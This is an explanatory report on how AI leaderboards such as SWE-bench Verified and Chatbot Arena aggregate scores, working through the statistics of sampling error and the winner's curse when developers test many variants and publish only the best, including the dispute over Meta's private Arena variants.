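# How best-results aggregation on AI leaderboards rewards selective entry

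## How leaderboards turn many results into one rank

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by how well they do on a common test. The test can be a fixed set of questions with known answers, or an ongoing poll in which people compare two systems' replies. The organisers reduce hundreds or thousands of results to one number per system and sort the table by that number.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that choose models by leaderboard rank, researchers who use rank to claim the state of the art, and funding bodies that use it to assess progress. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment using the scores from a single leaderboard. Policymakers can also use leaderboards to judge how far apart rival companies or countries are, though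 it is harder to establish how much they rely on them.

The board Willison had in mind is the Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), where users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models that were collecting votes there under aliases in March 2025, as Meta prepared to release its Llama 4 models. The effect of that testing on the ranking was later disputed. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the board's open-source ranking code, includes a sample top ten computed from votes released in July 2025. Its only Llama 4 row lists the name of an experimental version, a rating of 1067, and a range from 1059 to 1075. The table doesn't show how many versions Meta tried or how the others did.

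Each of those 27 models was a *variant*, one of several versions of a model that a developer could enter. Each was also an *entry*, a system submitted to a leaderboard and scored there, whether or not anyone publishes the score. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) uses "entry" more narrowly, for a visible record on the board with a name, a date, a score and a link. This report uses the wider sense because unpublished scores can influence which score a developer decides to publish.

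### Percentage correct on a fixed set of tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, each taken from a real GitHub issue in an open-source Python project. The system being tested gets the issue and the code, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. The score, "% Resolved", is the percentage of tasks solved.

Suppose a system solves 396 of the 500 tasks. Its observed score is 79.2%, the same as the two tied leaders in the snapshot of 173 entries that Xu and colleagues analysed. Its *true score*, which nobody can observe, is the average it would get over unlimited tasks of the same kind. The *sampling error* is the gap between the two scores that comes from using a limited number of tasks. It can raise or lower the observed score, because the 500 tasks may happen to be easier or harder for this system than others of the same kind.

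The *standard error* is the typical size of that gap. For questions that a system gets either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed share correct and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.792 and n = 500 it comes to √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or about 0.018. That is 1.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95% interval, here roughly 75.6% to 82.8%. Because n sits under a square root, precision is costly: to halve the standard error to 0.9 points, the organisers would need 2,000 tasks.

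The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical pool. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified were not drawn at random, since human annotators picked those with clear descriptions and sound tests. The board gives the exact share of these issues solved, so for someone who cared only about them, the only uncertainty would be the model's own variation from run to run. But a company that buys a coding system wants it to fix the next issue. For that purpose, it is sensible to treat the 500 as a sample from a larger pool, as long as the pool includes only issues that would have passed the same filter.

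The assumption that tasks are independent is shakier. SWE-bench draws on 12 Python repositories, and a system that does poorly on one codebase may fail several of its tasks. Miller's correction for grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark but raised it by only a tenth on another. The 1.8 points above could therefore be too small, and the simple formula doesn't show by how much.

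Comparing two systems requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Both attempt the same tasks, and tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so some of the random variation cancels out. If both score near 79% and their task-by-task results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again about 1.8 points. It would be 2.6 points if each system had attempted a separate set of 500 tasks.

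### Ratings from votes

The Arena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking.

Singh and colleagues explain that ranking models by win rate, the share of votes each one wins, is fair only if every model plays every other, because win rate doesn't account for which opponents a model faced. A good model that mostly faced the strongest opponents would look mediocre.

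The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method for ranking from paired comparisons. It gives every model a single number, its rating, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then on the Arena scale

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings give an even chance, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

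| A's lead over B, in points | Chance that A wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, and B wins 64% against model C. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, which implies that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if the two never met. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method, points out that adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing, so a rating of 1,500 has meaning only in comparison with other ratings.

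The Arena began in 2023 with Elo ratings, the system chess federations use. Elo uses the same formula but updates ratings after every game, which gives recent games more weight. This suits chess because players improve and decline. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained why LMSYS, the group behind the board, switched methods: most language models do not change once released, and LMSYS had the full history of votes, so it could ignore their order. In the version it adopted, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

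According to Singh and colleagues, the method requires unbiased sampling of the comparisons, a chain of match-ups that connects every model to every other, and transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One number per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model behind a name also has to stay the same, which is not guaranteed when a company hosts it. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version had a rating of 1201 and the newer one 1152. By the formula, the older version would have a 57% chance of winning a direct vote, although LMSYS acknowledged that a change in the users or in the mix of opponents might explain part of the gap.

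True score and sampling error apply to the Arena as they do to a question set. A model's true score on the Arena is the rating it would get from unlimited votes of the same kind, and its sampling error shrinks as votes come in. In mid-November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard listed the leading model at 1526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes and the runner-up at 1522 ± 5 after 20,779. The runner-up had about five times as many votes and half the margin of error. If these are 95% intervals, as in LMArena's published example, the leader's standard error was about 5 points.

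The kind of votes collected can change more than a fixed list of tasks does, though. In May 2026 the Arena began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that it converts into comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the prompts in those sessions as longer and harder, with more coding. A change like that can shift the true score, and collecting more votes won't average out the shift.

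### From score to rank

The last step is to sort the models by score. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher score, so ranks show the order of the models but not the gaps between their scores. On 22 November 2026, the text board of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, 7 points ahead of the next model, which amounts to winning 51 of every 100 votes between them. According to Xu and colleagues, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks at 0.2 points each.

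Arena now lists a rank spread beside each rank to show some of the uncertainty that the rank alone leaves out. It defines the spread as the best and worst rank a model could have given all the models' confidence intervals. In the mid-November table, both the leader and the runner-up had a spread of 1 to 3.

In the examples so far, each entry has its own row, and some models have more than one. Claude Opus 4.6 was 7th on the November board at its high setting and 13th without it. Martinez and Franch counted 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified by September 2025, from only 59 distinct approaches. An approach is a method, such as SWE-agent, that its makers can run with different language models. Many of the extra rows simply compare models. For example, most of a batch of weaker results from August 2025 came from running one simple agent with different models.

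Readers usually want to know which company is ahead, which requires an *aggregation rule* for turning a company's several results into one standing. Suppose a developer enters three systems, which score 74, 79 and 72 in that order, and a rival enters one that scores 76. The developer leads with 79 if its best result counts, but trails with 72 if its latest counts and with 75 if the average counts. Adding up the scores puts it far ahead only because it entered three times. AI leaderboards seldom state a rule for developers, but a reader who scans down the table to the first Google or Anthropic row has applied the "best" rule without thinking about it. Singh and colleagues also use this rule in one of their charts, which places each company by its maximum Arena score.

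### What an entrant can choose

How much an aggregation rule matters depends on entrants' freedom to choose how many attempts to make, which results to publish, and which tasks to enter. *Selective entry* means making any of these choices to improve one's rank. *Best-of-k* means making k attempts and counting or publishing only the highest score. *Selective disclosure* means publishing some results and withholding others after seeing them. Making several attempts doesn't by itself harm a ranking if every score is published. Best-of-k raises the expected score even when all k attempts are equally good.

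Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows a developer to test several variants of an unreleased model, each under its own anonymous label. Each test runs until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. Arena then sends the result to the developer privately. According to the FAQ, companies try many variations before a release to find the best one.

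Arena's policy is stricter for models already on the market. Once a test of such a model begins, Arena will not pause or stop it, and it releases the score at the end. A model that was tested anonymously before its public release carries a "preliminary" tag, introduced in September 2025, until it receives enough new votes. Developers have little say over the tasks within a board, because users write the prompts, but Arena has separate boards for text, images, search, web development and more.

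SWE-bench publishes its tasks and a guide to running the evaluation, so a team can score itself as often as it can afford and submit the run it prefers. Everyone on the Verified board faces the same 500 tasks, but a team can choose which board to enter. Of the approaches Martinez and Franch found, 36 appeared only on Verified, 29 only on the smaller Lite board, and 23 on both. The organisers also keep a "bash only" view, for which they run every language model themselves in one minimal setup, so developers don't control the number of attempts or the surrounding software.

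A developer has the most freedom when it publishes its own table. The announcement of a new model commonly includes a table of benchmark scores comparing it with its rivals. This table works as a leaderboard run by one of the entrants, because the developer decides how many times to run each test, which runs to report, and which benchmarks to include.

A company may even decide how much of a benchmark to use. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group Epoch AI runs the test, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reason can be innocent, since some tasks do not run reliably on a given company's machines. Epoch AI itself drops 16, and Anthropic later fixed the problem and went back to all 500. But two percentages listed under the same benchmark name can come from slightly different tests.

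## Why the best of several scores overstates ability

Sampling error is about as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so a single score is right on average. But when a developer makes several attempts and publishes the highest score, that score tends to exceed the true one, because sampling error has usually raised it. This tendency is called the *winner's curse*.

The size of the effect follows from fairly simple probability theory. The numerical examples below use invented scores to show how the formulas behave, unless a source is named beside them.

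### The best of k equal entries

Suppose several entries have the same true score, and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. With two entries, there is a one in four chance that both score below their true score, so the higher score is too high three times out of four. With ten entries, the highest score is too low only if all ten are, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

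To find out how much too high the best one is, let m(k) be the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

expected best score = true score + s × m(k)

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, derive the expected best of k scores from the fact that the best is below some value x only if all k scores are. If F(x) is the chance that one score is below x, the chance that all k are below x is F(x) to the power k. This gives the distribution of the best score, and the average of that distribution is the expected best. For normal errors, raising the true score by a point raises the expected best by a point, and doubling s doubles its excess over the true score, so one list of values of m(k) covers every true score and every s.

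The value for two entries can be found by hand, because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. For two standard normal draws, the expected average is zero and the expected gap is 2/√π, so m(2) is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists exact expressions up to k = 5 and notes that no formula for general k appears to be known. Values for larger k come from numerical integration. Those in the second column below are from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide.

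| Attempts, k | m(k) | √(2 ln k) | Expected luck in the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.3 |

The last column is for a test of 500 questions on which every entry has a true score of 75%. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500), or about 1.9 points. A developer who enters ten such systems can expect the best to score about 78%, even though each has a true score of 75%.

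The third column shows the usual approximation for m(k), the square root of 2 ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm. Like m(k), it keeps rising, but ever more slowly. It is too high for any realistic number of attempts, by about 40% at k = 10. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, gives the next term in the expansion, which lowers the estimate for 50 attempts from 2.80 to 2.31, close to the exact 2.25.

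*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof that the approximation is also a strict upper limit. For any positive number d, the proof replaces each error with the exponential of d times the error. The largest of the k exponentials cannot exceed their sum, which for normal errors averages k × exp(d²s²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln k)/d + ds²/2. Choosing d to minimize this bound gives s√(2 ln k). The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, so correlation between attempts cannot raise the expected largest error above this limit.

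### Attempts that share their questions

When the variants' errors are correlated, luck raises the best score less, often much less. A developer's variants normally answer the same questions, and if those happen to be easy, all the variants score too high together. Only the part of the error that differs from variant to variant can help one of them come out on top.

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two variants. Each error can then be written as

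error = s × ( √r × Z + √(1 − r) × e )

where Z is a standard normal draw that all the variants share and e is a separate draw for each. Z moves every score by the same amount, and over all the question sets that the organisers might have used it averages zero. The expected excess comes entirely from e:

expected luck = s × √(1 − r) × m(k)

With r = 0.5, the factor √(1 − r) is 0.71, so the best of ten scores on the 500-question test gains about 2.1 points from luck instead of 3.0.

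Some evidence suggests that 0.5 is a reasonable value for r. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models question by question. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. Independent errors would have made it twice as large. For two models with equal variances, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r) times that of a single score, so this result implies an r of about 0.5.

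Wang also splits the noise into two sources. Question noise comes from the particular choice of questions, and answer noise comes from the language model, which can answer the same question differently each time. When a developer runs one unchanged model several times, the runs share all of the question noise and none of the answer noise, so r is the share of the variance that comes from the questions. In the statistical model that Wang fitted to the data, that share is one half. Luck would then raise the best score from repeated runs of a single model about as much as it raises the best score from a typical set of different models.

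For sibling variants, the correlation depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems). Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of about 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmarks equally gives GSM8K as much weight as MMLU, even though GSM8K is far noisier because it is smaller. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the sampling variance in the combined score, and the siblings' correlation on it was only 0.40. Their correlation on the combined score was 0.46.

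The correlation rose again, to 0.92, when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. The right figure depends on whether a hypothetical new test would have new questions on the same subjects or cover new subjects. With s held at 1.9 points, the expected luck in the best of ten is 2.2 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.8 points at 0.92. So even with access to the variants, the estimate of luck is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

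Another way to express the correction is as the number of independent attempts that would gain as much from luck. Singh and colleagues found 27 Meta variants on the Arena, and a table from the University of Washington gives m(27) as 2.00. If the variants' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 27 would gain as much as about eight independent ones. Yang and Chen make a similar comparison for the lead a developer needs before an outsider can rule out luck at the usual 5% level. In their scenarios, 27 correlated attempts raised the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones.

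The correlation may also change as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several hundred models' answers to MMLU questions and found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are more accurate models. This suggests that variants of strong models differ less by luck, though agreement on wrong answers is a different measure from r and there is no simple way to convert one to the other.

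### How much of the winner's lead is real

Developers test several variants because they expect some to be better than others. Suppose the variants' true scores are also normally distributed, with standard deviation t, and again assume for now that their errors are independent. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and the best of k should beat the average variant by m(k)√(t² + s²).

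Part of this lead is real. Any variant's observed lead over the average is the sum of a true lead, with variance t², and an error, with variance s². A high sum is evidence that both parts are high, and under normality the expected true lead is a fixed share of the observed one:

real share of the lead = t² / (t² + s²)

The rest is luck. This share is the same for the winner as for any other variant, because the developer chose only on observed scores. Once we know the winner's score, knowing that it was the highest adds no information about its ability.

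If the variants share questions, the unshared variance (1 − r)s² replaces s². The table uses the 500-question test with r = 0.5 and ten variants.

| Spread in true score, t | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 point | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 points | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 points | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |

As the variants become more different, the winner's lead grows, but luck contributes less to it because a clearly better variant can win without luck. The winner's curse is therefore worst among near-equals, such as the top entries on a crowded leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of the leading score.

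A *fresh retest* scores the chosen entry again on items or votes that played no part in choosing it. The new error is independent of the old one and averages zero, so on average the retest removes the part of the lead that came from luck and keeps the part that came from ability. In the row for t = 2, the winner's expected lead falls from 3.7 points to 2.5.

Bajgar and colleagues ran something close to this experiment with older and smaller models. They trained each model many times and scored every copy on two separate sets of data, one for choosing the best copy and one for testing it. When the copies differed only in the random numbers used during training, the correlation between the two scores was 0.10 for an image classifier and 0.18 for a reading-comprehension model. When the reading model's settings also varied, the correlation was 0.83. If the scores are normally distributed, this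 correlation is roughly the share of the winner's lead that remains on a retest. Choosing among copies that differed only in their random numbers therefore produced almost no lasting gain, while most of the gain from choosing among different settings was real.

A retest has to use new questions. Rerunning the winner on the original questions gives a fresh draw of the random variation in its answers, but doesn't remove any luck it had in being well suited to those questions.

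Even the part of the lead that isn't luck may not all reflect general ability. A variant can have a higher true score because it has learned the answer format, programming language or style of reply that a particular test rewards. Suppose the variance of 4 in the row for t = 2 consists of 1 from general ability and 3 from skill at this type of test. The winner's expected lead of 3.7 points then consists of 0.6 points of general ability, 1.9 of test-specific skill and 1.2 of luck. A fresh retest of the same kind would still show a lead of 2.5 points, even though three-quarters of it won't carry over to other work.

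Making the test longer doesn't remove the test-specific part of the lead either. With unlimited questions, the luck would vanish and the best of ten would lead by 3.1 points, but three-quarters of that lead would still be test-specific. Xu and colleagues accept the same limit for their method of removing luck from scores, because the corrected score's relevance to practical use depends on how well the benchmark represents that use. To measure the general part, someone has to test the winner on a different kind of task.

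### What counting only the best rewards

Another attempt can never lower an entrant's result under a best-of-k rule. If the attempts are equally good, the tenth has a one in ten chance of becoming the new best and raises the best score by 0.05 standard errors on average, compared with 0.56 for the second. On the 500-question test with r = 0.5, the average gain is about 0.8 points for the second attempt, 0.07 for the tenth and 0.01 for the fiftieth. A developer has reason to continue until the expected gain is worth less than the cost of an attempt, which may take many attempts if each costs little more than running the test again.

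Unequal budgets therefore distort the comparison between developers. If one makes 50 attempts and another makes 2, and all their models are equally good, the first can expect to finish 2.3 points ahead. If every pair of entries is also equally correlated, the first has a 96% chance of holding first place, because it made 50 of the 52 attempts. A developer whose true score is 1.5 points below a rival's can still expect to finish about 0.6 points ahead if it makes ten attempts to the rival's one. Bajgar and colleagues warned in 2018 that reporting the best result turns research into a race in computing power, and noted that papers usually left out the number of attempts.

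Ranking developers by their best score also favours variability. Suppose two developers each average 75% across their attempts, with standard deviations of 1 point and 3 points. After ten attempts each, their expected best scores are 76.5% and 79.6%. The more variable developer would still rank higher if its average were up to 3 points lower. If developers were ranked by average score, the two would tie at 75%, and the more variable one would rank lower if its average were lower.

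An entrant can increase the variability t by trying bolder changes. Some of that variability is useful, because a search across very different designs is more likely to find a good one. But randomness alone also raises the best score. Language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from the questions than the answers at 0.2, and the reverse at 0.8. Repeated runs share the question noise but not the answer noise, so a developer that publishes its best run benefits more from luck at the higher temperature, even though a single run is about as noisy at either setting.

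Because the best of several scores overstates ability, a leaderboard that counts only the best result discourages good measurement. A developer with ten runs of one model could average them, which would remove most of the answer noise and give an expected score of 75%. If it publishes the best run instead, it can expect 77.1%.

All these rewards are larger on a small test, because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. With r = 0.5 and a true score of 75%, the best of ten scores gains 6.7 points from luck on 50 questions, 2.1 on 500 and 1.1 on 2,000. Xu and colleagues derive the same scaling for whole leaderboards, where halving the winner's expected overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Of the 14 benchmarks they examined, the two that needed the largest corrections had 50 tasks each.

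Choosing the best of several vote-based scores overstates ability in the same way, but variants on the Arena collect separate votes on separate prompts. Their errors should therefore be close to independent, so correlation should do little to reduce the overstatement. The leader's standard error in November 2026 was about 5 points after 4,273 votes, which implies roughly 10 points after 1,000, the minimum for a private test. The best of ten equally good variants would then appear about 16 points better than it is, before any later votes arrive. Arena has run its own simulations to estimate the effect.

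There is still a reasonable case for counting the best result. Bajgar and colleagues note that people who build products often train several models and use only the best, so their customers don't get the average model. They propose reporting the expected best of a fixed number of attempts, such as five, for every method. This still reflects how builders choose models, but removes the advantage of making more attempts.

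### How far the assumptions hold

The formula for m(k) assumes normally distributed errors, which makes little difference for scores in the middle of the scale. In the 500-question example, the exact distribution is slightly lopsided, which lowers the expected luck in the best of ten by only about 0.03 points. The formula fails near the top of the scale. For ten entries with a true score of 98% on a 50-question test, it gives an expected best score of 101%. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them gets every question right, and the expected luck is 2 points, not the 3 that the formula gives.

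True scores are less likely than sampling error to be normally distributed, and the upper tail of their distribution matters most here. *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables* (2015) sets out the classical result that the maximum of many independent draws can follow only three types of limiting distribution, depending on whether the upper tail has a hard end, thins out quickly or thins out slowly. If the tail is heavy, meaning it thins out slowly, extra attempts stay valuable for much longer. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) derives a limit that grows as a power of k for one heavy-tailed family, the Pareto distributions. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, going from 10 attempts to 80 doubles the limit, while for a normal distribution it raises m(k) by 58%. Scores might be heavy-tailed if most changes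 to a model did nothing and a rare one helped enormously.

Bajgar and colleagues' reading model shows the opposite pattern. With settings chosen at random, the expected test score of the selected copy was 61.3% after one attempt, 63.3% after five and 63.5% after twenty. A normal distribution matched to the middle half of their scores predicts a gain of about 2.1 points after five attempts, close to the observed 2.0, but 3.3 after twenty, well above the observed 2.2. Many settings were poor and the good ones had similar scores near the top of the range, so attempts after the fifth added little.

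Dropping the assumption of normality gives a looser limit. For independent attempts with the same average and standard deviation, the expected best is at most (k − 1)/√(2k − 1) standard deviations above the average, whatever the distribution. At k = 10 this is 2.06, compared with 1.54 for normal errors. For two attempts that may be correlated, *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) gives a limit that works out to 0.71 × s × √(1 − r) when both have the same average and spread. The normal formula gives 0.56 × s × √(1 − r), so the reduction for correlation does not depend on normality, at least for pairs.

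Using a single value of r is also a simplification. Yang and Chen describe a family of many near-copies plus one variant that behaves differently. The average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer a separate chance of a lucky score. Yang and Chen therefore use the lowest correlation between any two variants for a cautious test.

The more serious problem is that attempts are often not a fixed set, because developers look at one score before they build the next variant. Yang and Chen say that their method doesn't cover this, as do Bajgar and colleagues. If a developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, some of them will have helped only by chance on those questions. This luck can build up from one variant to the next, and m(k) no longer limits it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies automated searches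 for better prompts, in which a program repeatedly revises the instructions given to a model and tests them on benchmark questions. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, the winning prompt's score on the questions used in the search could be too high, sometimes by enough to change whether tuning appeared to beat the default prompt.

Stopping once a score is high enough has a similar effect. A developer that needs to beat its model's true score by 3 points on the 500-question test has about a 6% chance with each independent attempt. If it keeps trying until it succeeds, it will always get the score it needs, after about 16 attempts on average.

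Developers also weigh cost, speed, safety and results on other tests, and each weakens the link between the published score and the choice. If the correlation between a developer's overall judgement and the benchmark score is c, the winner's expected lead on the benchmark is c times what the formulas above give. A developer who chose purely on cost would publish an unbiased result if cost had no relation to the score. So would one who chose on a private test whose errors were unrelated to the benchmark's, although the published score would still reflect any real superiority that the private test detected. The tables therefore overstate luck for a developer who tries a fixed set of variants and weighs several things, and may understate it for one who tunes repeatedly against the benchmark.

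If the developer publishes every score, most of these assumptions become unnecessary. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compare ways to estimate the expected best of n attempts from a longer list of results without assuming a particular distribution. For the developer whose three systems scored 74, 79 and 72, the best scores in the three possible pairs are 79, 79 and 74, so the expected best of two attempts is estimated at 77.3. If the same score can be drawn twice, the estimate is 76.6. The method without repeats is right on average but varies more from sample to sample. It picked the wrong one of two text classifiers more often, and Dodge and colleagues recommend the method that allows repeats. Both methods still treat the attempts as independent draws and need the full list of scores. Someone who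 sees only the 79 would have to know or guess how many other scores there were.

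## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders have come closer to counting developers' unpublished scores on the Arena than on any other leaderboard. Singh and colleagues assembled records of two million battles (votes between two anonymous answers) from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They concluded that a handful of large companies had gained an unfair lead by testing many variants in private and publishing only the best. Arena, then called LMArena, replied that the paper got several facts wrong and greatly overstated the effect.

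Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at the AI company Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere enters its own models on the board. Singh and colleagues disclose this and explain how it led to the study. One of Cohere's models seemed to get fewer votes than its proprietary rivals, so they asked the organisers about it in November 2024 and learned in those talks that some companies were testing several variants at once. Arena was defending the credibility of its own leaderboard.

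### Counting the hidden variants

Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so the two million battles were of little use for finding private variants. Singh and colleagues had to collect their own sample of about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked each anonymous model who had made it, and attributed the model to a company if its replies consistently named that company. For example, replies from a model labelled "anonymous-test" identified it 73 times as Grok, xAI's chatbot.

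"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private model variants from Meta and 10 from Google on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard. Amazon came third with 7, according to the technology news site The Decoder. No academic laboratory had any. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. Cohere had four on the main leaderboard, all of which it entered for the study.

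Asking a model who made it is not a reliable test. Models under several of the anonymous labels answered that they were ChatGPT, but Singh and colleagues attributed those labels to LMArena itself because their names marked them as routers, systems that pass each prompt to another model. They could have misattributed other labels where the error was harder to spot. Still, the count is more likely too low than too high, since a small sample can miss a variant that appeared only briefly. The comparison between companies is weaker because the three months happened to include Meta's preparations for Llama 4, and a company with no release due that spring would have had less to test.

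Arena denied favouritism but did not dispute the figure of 27. It said that any provider could submit as many public and private variants as it liked if there was capacity, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. By Arena's count, which includes image models, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

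Arena also denied that the policy was secret, saying its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly in a future version of the rules that all providers may test several variants. That suggests the earlier wording was unclear on this point, and a small laboratory could have read the rules without realising it was allowed to enter ten versions of one model.

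Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period their sample covers. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model took the lead on November 21. They argue that a company is unlikely to lead twice in a week unless it is testing several variants in parallel. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a company could also hold back a finished model until a rival moves ahead.

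### The simulated gain

Singh and colleagues estimated the value of private testing by simulating a developer whose variants differ in quality. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew that many true Arena scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200, kept the highest, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. As the main text describes it, the simulation contains no votes and therefore no sampling error, so all of the gain comes from picking variants that really are better at winning Arena votes.

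The size of the gain depends on how much the variants differ, and the paper gives two incompatible results. In the main text and the summary of that section, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points. In an appendix about the same chart, testing 20 variants raises it by 50. The expected maximum of normal draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws and 1.87 for 20, so the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The lower figure is probably the corrected one, because Arena had objected to a claimed gain of more than 100 points and said it was working with the researchers to amend the paper.

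The appendix also works through an example that includes voting noise. A developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that selecting the best variant gains about 56 points. They use the approximation √(2 ln k), where k is the number of variants, but this is too high for 50 variants, and the exact expected maximum gives 47 points. About 43 of those points reflect real differences in true score, and 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain bias, and much of the later disagreement comes from that word.

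### Two live tests

Singh and colleagues also entered models on the Arena itself, because simulations can't show how real variants behave. In March 2025 they submitted Aya-Vision-8B under two labels without telling Arena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

Arena complained that the researchers had reported these scores without the confidence intervals it had given them. It listed the first copy at 1069, plus or minus 27 points, and the second at 1054 (two points higher than in the paper), with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of the difference is about 17 points, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in three.

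So the result is ordinary, as Arena said, and gives no reason to doubt the rating method. But it also illustrates Singh and colleagues' point. A developer that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places from noise alone. Picking the better of two such copies would gain a developer about 7 points on average.

The second test was closer to what a developer would do. Cohere had two candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. Singh and colleagues entered both, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If the margins of error were about the same as for the smaller model, two equally good models would differ by 38 points only about one time in 40, so some of the difference was probably real.

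The 38-point gap is the paper's only direct evidence of how much sibling variants differ, and it comes from a single pair of scores. It is consistent with a standard deviation anywhere from about 14 points to several hundred, so it cannot show whether the 27 or the 65 points implied by the simulations is closer to the truth. No one retested the higher-scoring version on fresh votes, which would have shown how much of its lead lasted.

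### How much luck adds

Arena objected that the simulated gain came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It expanded on this in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, where it also criticized the simulation for sampling from a normal distribution instead of fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to votes. The second complaint matters little, because the error in a rating based on thousands of votes is close to normal. The complaint about the variance is correct, because the same simulation would have shown a small gain with a smaller assumed variance, and the researchers' paper has no data to justify a particular value.

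Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data and entering identical copies of a model so that any gain had to be luck. It reported that the best of 50 copies scored about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes.

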